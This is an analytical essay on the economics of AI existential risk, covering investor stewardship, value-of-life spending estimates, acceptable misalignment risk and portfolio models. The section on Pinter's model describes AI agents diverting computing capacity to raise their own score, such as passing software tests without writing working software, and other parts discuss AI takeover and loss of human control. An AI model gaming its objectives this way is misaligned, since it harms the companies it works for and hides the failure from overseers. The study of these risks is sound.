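*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that nobody has central control over frontier AI, and looks first to the labs and then to large investors to restrain it. It recommends that labs publish who makes decisions and keep a register of those decisions. Calvello suggests that investors ask whether a company has someone with the authority to stop a deployment, whether that person has ever used it, and who outside the company can verify its controls.

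As of 2022, Sanjay had seen no asset owner willing to accept an explicit loss to have an impact. None of the voting policies that Majority Action quotes sets a loss appetite for AI either. The measures in those policies are disclosure, training for directors and better risk management, which presumably cost a large company far less than 0.1% of its value. On the original figures, they would pay for themselves if they removed even 0.4% of the danger. They might not remove any, because most of them address other problems.

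## What changes when gains from AGI and human lives are counted?

Counting human lives makes it worth paying far more to prevent misaligned AGI, while counting the gains from aligned AGI makes it less attractive to stop AGI altogether. Sanjay's model counts neither. If everyone in a pension scheme dies, the model includes only the loss of their pensions, and it values a world with aligned AGI no more highly than one without AGI.

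That may suit a trustee whose duty is to protect members' money. The members themselves have more at stake, and so do governments.

### The value of a statistical life

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and US government agencies use a figure of about $10m when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. It does not measure how much money anyone would accept in return for certain death.

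*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure of $10m per life to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next 20 years, people could justify paying roughly 5% of GDP a year to remove it.

The expected loss is much smaller if only money is counted. For a saver with $100,000, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1,000, while Jones's method values a 1% chance of dying at $100,000. The method becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because people can't pay more than they have, but the gap is large enough to remain even after a big correction.

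Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that 4% may not have been the right amount. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts the parallel because Covid caused deaths people could count and the costs of fighting it were clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it's less obvious what the money would buy.

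### How much should society spend on safety?

People should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent on it does no more good than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10m is about 180 years of consumption for the average American. With values Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety. The 0.01 is the weakest of the three numbers, and Lashkari marks it with two question marks.

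Jones's full model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75%. In this baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
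|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |

The best amount to spend falls if money works worse than in the baseline, because spending it achieves less, and also if money works much better, because a smaller amount is enough. If money works only a fifth as well as in the baseline, the best amount is zero.

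Since nobody knows these values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Jones repeats this in the published version, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

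The percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high, even if all its assumptions are right. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but it would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10m. The draft seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year to calculate the cost.

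If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline buys only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount is zero, as it is in most of the simulations. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, and at a 5% risk the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Spending is also worthwhile at a 1% risk if people care about the next generation, which Jones accounts for by tripling the value at stake. This would raise the benefit of the first dollar to about $1.27.

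The $100,000 limit still holds because it doesn't depend on the curve, and programmes that cost much less could still be justified. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100bn a year, or a third of 1% of US GDP, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost about $2,800 per person, so it would break even if it removed about 3% of a 1% risk. Jones's curve implies that it would remove only about 1% of that risk. But on that curve, the first trillion dollars works hardly any better than the second. That seems pessimistic, because the field has so little funding and could start with the most promising projects.

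### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Safety spending may also slow AI development. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect development too, which makes it hard to treat safety and development as separate choices. If the proposals do slow development, people also lose whatever they would have gained from having AGI sooner.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much danger those gains could justify. In one scenario, people keep control of the economy, AI poses no danger, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions. If it is aligned, consumption grows much faster, perhaps by 30% a year. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately.

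Let W be the total wellbeing in a scenario, with future years discounted, and p the probability of misalignment. A planner who wants the best for humanity is indifferent between the scenarios when:

(1 − p) × W(aligned AI) = W(no AI)

The planner would accept a risk of up to 50% if aligned AI would double total wellbeing, but only about 1% if it would raise total wellbeing by 1%. So the acceptable risk depends on how much better off people would be if they became enormously richer.

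Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the wellbeing that people get from consumption C:

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The parameter θ (theta) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When θ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed 1 / (θ − 1), which is 2 when θ is 1.5 and 1 when θ is 2.

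This table gives the highest acceptable probability of misalignment at a 3% discount rate. The last column is a recalculation with a different starting level of consumption.

| θ | 10% growth | 30% growth | 30% growth, if people now consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 0.54% |

When θ is 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get growth of 10% or more, because endless growth then has infinite value. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which is in line with most estimates of how people behave. They conclude that a sensible planner would not build such an AI unless it were almost completely safe.

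The acceptable risk is so small at 1.5 partly because of where Growiec and Prettner set the zero point. Their formula gives no value to life at subsistence, where C is 1. Their results imply that C is about 47,000 today. That looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would mean that people can subsist on a dollar a year. With C at 47,000, wellbeing is already 1.991 out of a possible 2. Even infinite wealth could raise it by less than half a percent, so no risk above half a percent could be worth taking.

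If people today instead consume 100 times what they need to subsist, wellbeing starts at 1.8 out of 2, and the acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to 6.2%. The 0.28% figure is therefore not robust. The curvature still matters a great deal, since raising θ from 1 to 2 divides the acceptable risk by more than 100. In the central estimates of B and C, the chance of extinction if AGI arrives is about 5.5%, which is below the 6.2% limit but about 20 times the 0.28% limit. The chance of an AI takeover of any kind in the same estimates is 22%. Anyone who considers permanent loss of control as bad as extinction would need a θ close to 1 to accept that risk.

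The acceptable risk also depends on the discount rate. At a θ of 1 and 30% growth, it is 69% with a discount rate of 1% and 34% with a rate of 5%. A patient planner accepts more risk because the deaths would come immediately and most of the gains later. If the deaths come later, the effect reverses. With a 3% rate and a θ of 1, the planner would even accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With a θ of 1.5, the delay would have to be at least 196 years. Many people would reject both conclusions, which suggests that discounting future lives at 3% a year leaves out something they care about.

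Growiec and Prettner count only growth in consumption, but aligned AGI might also cure diseases. In a 2024 model summarised by Jones, AI raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People with a θ of 1 would accept a 33% risk of extinction, and those with a θ of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If AI would also halve death rates, even people with a θ of 3 would accept about 25%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does, and a selfish person has no reason to care whether cancer or AI kills them. Lashkari questions whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. If it is worse, the acceptable risk is lower.

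A planner who would take a large risk to get the gains would still give up a lot to reduce that risk. With a θ of 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the sacrifice would put consumption only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were no such AI.

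### Why companies ignore part of the risk

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models many companies that each decide how much AI to install. Each company counts only its own losses, while a planner would count all of them.

Each company hands some computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent cares partly about the company's profits and partly about a score that its owner doesn't value, such as passing a test of its software without writing software that works. It spends some of the capacity on useful work and diverts the rest to raising its score. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the likelier it is that a disaster destroys part of everyone's income:

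q = 1 − e^(−kX)

Here q is the probability of the disaster, X is the total capacity diverted, and k measures how dangerous diversion is. If diverting 10% of all capacity brings a 1% chance of disaster, k is about 0.1, and diverting 2% brings a 0.2% chance.

Suppose there are 10,000 equal companies, and one of them installs more AI. Its agent diverts some of the new capacity, which raises the expected losses of all the companies by $1m in total. The company bears only $100 of that. Its owners may know exactly how dangerous diversion is and value their shares accordingly, but they treat the danger as something they can't change. Every other company reasons the same way, so together they install too much. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, people would be best off with 14% less AI capacity than companies choose to install.

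A universal owner with shares in all 10,000 companies would count far more of the $1m, but it still wouldn't count the wages workers lose in a disaster.

Market prices also affect how much the agents divert. When they divert more, companies produce less and hire fewer people, so wages fall. Lower wages make useful work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. But a higher risk of disaster gives them less reason to do useful work, because a disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' scores.

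The conclusion that companies install too much AI doesn't always hold when there is more than one industry. In another example, extra AI capacity at companies that make consumer devices raises the price of software, and the agents at software companies respond by diverting less. Total diversion falls, and people are better off.

Pinter also lets owners pay for checks that make diversion less rewarding. Adding checks without changing anything else doesn't necessarily help, because it raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. But moving a little money from AI capacity to checks makes people better off, because it reduces the danger without reducing production. Sanjay wants AI companies to make a similar shift by moving engineers onto alignment work.

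No one has measured how much capacity AI agents divert, so Pinter asked AI models to estimate it. Four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each assessed an imaginary economy of 10,000 software companies over one year three times. By their central estimates, agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a disaster that year is 0.10% to 1.33%. The disaster would destroy 10–20% of income, so the expected loss is about 0.01% to 0.24% of a year's income. That is small compared with Sanjay's figures, which imply a 0.26% chance each year of losing all assets permanently.

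The central answers also imply that the danger barely increases diversion, in one case from 2% to 2.011%. But in two of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied, the chance of a disaster is 68% and 83%, with people losing more than half their income. Pinter also found a combination of values, all within one response's ranges, for which the same economy could settle at either no diversion or 28%, depending on what the agents expected each other to do.

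These answers are guesses, and the models' definitions of diversion varied. Some answers were about an agent cheating on a test inside one company, while others were about an agent interfering with systems that many companies share. The setting also holds AI abilities fixed for a year, so the answers apply to agents like today's and are of very little use for estimating the effects of AGI.

### Adding the gains to the simple model

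Let G be the gain in the value of investors' assets if AGI is aligned. The expected change in the value of the portfolio is then:

Expected change = A × [(1 − B) × G − B × C]

G and C are both measured here against a world without AGI, so including in C the boom that investors miss when AGI is misaligned would count that boom twice.

Suppose A is 20%, B and C are each 50%, and aligned AGI would double the value of all assets, so that G is 100%. The expected change is 20% × [50% × 100% − 50% × 50%] = 5%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, a £100bn fund gains £100bn in ten and loses £100bn in five. Its average gain is £5bn, whereas the original model gives an average loss of £5bn.

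This table shows what two actions would be worth to the fund, before their costs. One stops AGI permanently, and the other lowers B from 50% to 45%, which removes a tenth of the danger.

| G | Expected change with AGI | Value of stopping AGI | Value of lowering B to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −£5bn | £5bn | £0.5bn |
| 50% | £0 | £0 | £1bn |
| 100% | +£5bn | −£5bn | £1.5bn |
| 200% | +£15bn | −£15bn | £2.5bn |

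As the gain grows, stopping AGI becomes a worse investment and aligning it becomes a better one. Stopping AGI prevents the loss but also gives up the gain. Alignment work turns some futures with a loss into futures with a gain, so each percentage point cut from B is worth A × (G + C) instead of A × C. When G is 100%, the fund could justify paying three times as much for alignment work as the original model implies.

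Stopping AGI makes financial sense only if G is below B × C / (1 − B). This threshold is 50% with the original figures and 40% with the central ones. The probability of AGI doesn't affect the threshold, because it scales gains and losses equally.

Alignment work is worth less if it delays AGI or makes it less useful. If the work lowers B to 45% but also cuts G from 100% to 90%, the fund is still £0.4bn better off than without the work. If G falls below about 86%, the fund is worse off. The case is therefore strongest for work that costs little and doesn't delay AGI or make it less useful, such as better testing or research that companies can do while they keep developing their models.

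None of these sources estimates G. Economic growth of 30% a year would probably make some companies hugely valuable, but competition could pass most of the gains to customers, and higher interest rates could hold down the price of every asset. Share prices may also already include some of the gain, in which case stopping AGI would lower them.

Adding human lives can reverse the result again. With the same figures and G at 100%, AGI makes a saver with $100,000 on average $5,000 richer. But there is a 10% chance of misaligned AGI, and if 14% of those cases end in extinction, as in the central case for C, the saver has a 1.4% chance of being killed. At $10m a life, avoiding that risk is worth $140,000, far more than the financial gain.

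Aligned AGI might also save the saver's life, and its probability is 10% too. To make up for the danger, it would have to lower the saver's chance of dying early from other causes by about 14 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from medicine, though perhaps not for someone old or seriously ill. Stopping AGI would remove the danger but also any cures AGI might bring, while lowering B would make the cures more likely and the danger smaller.
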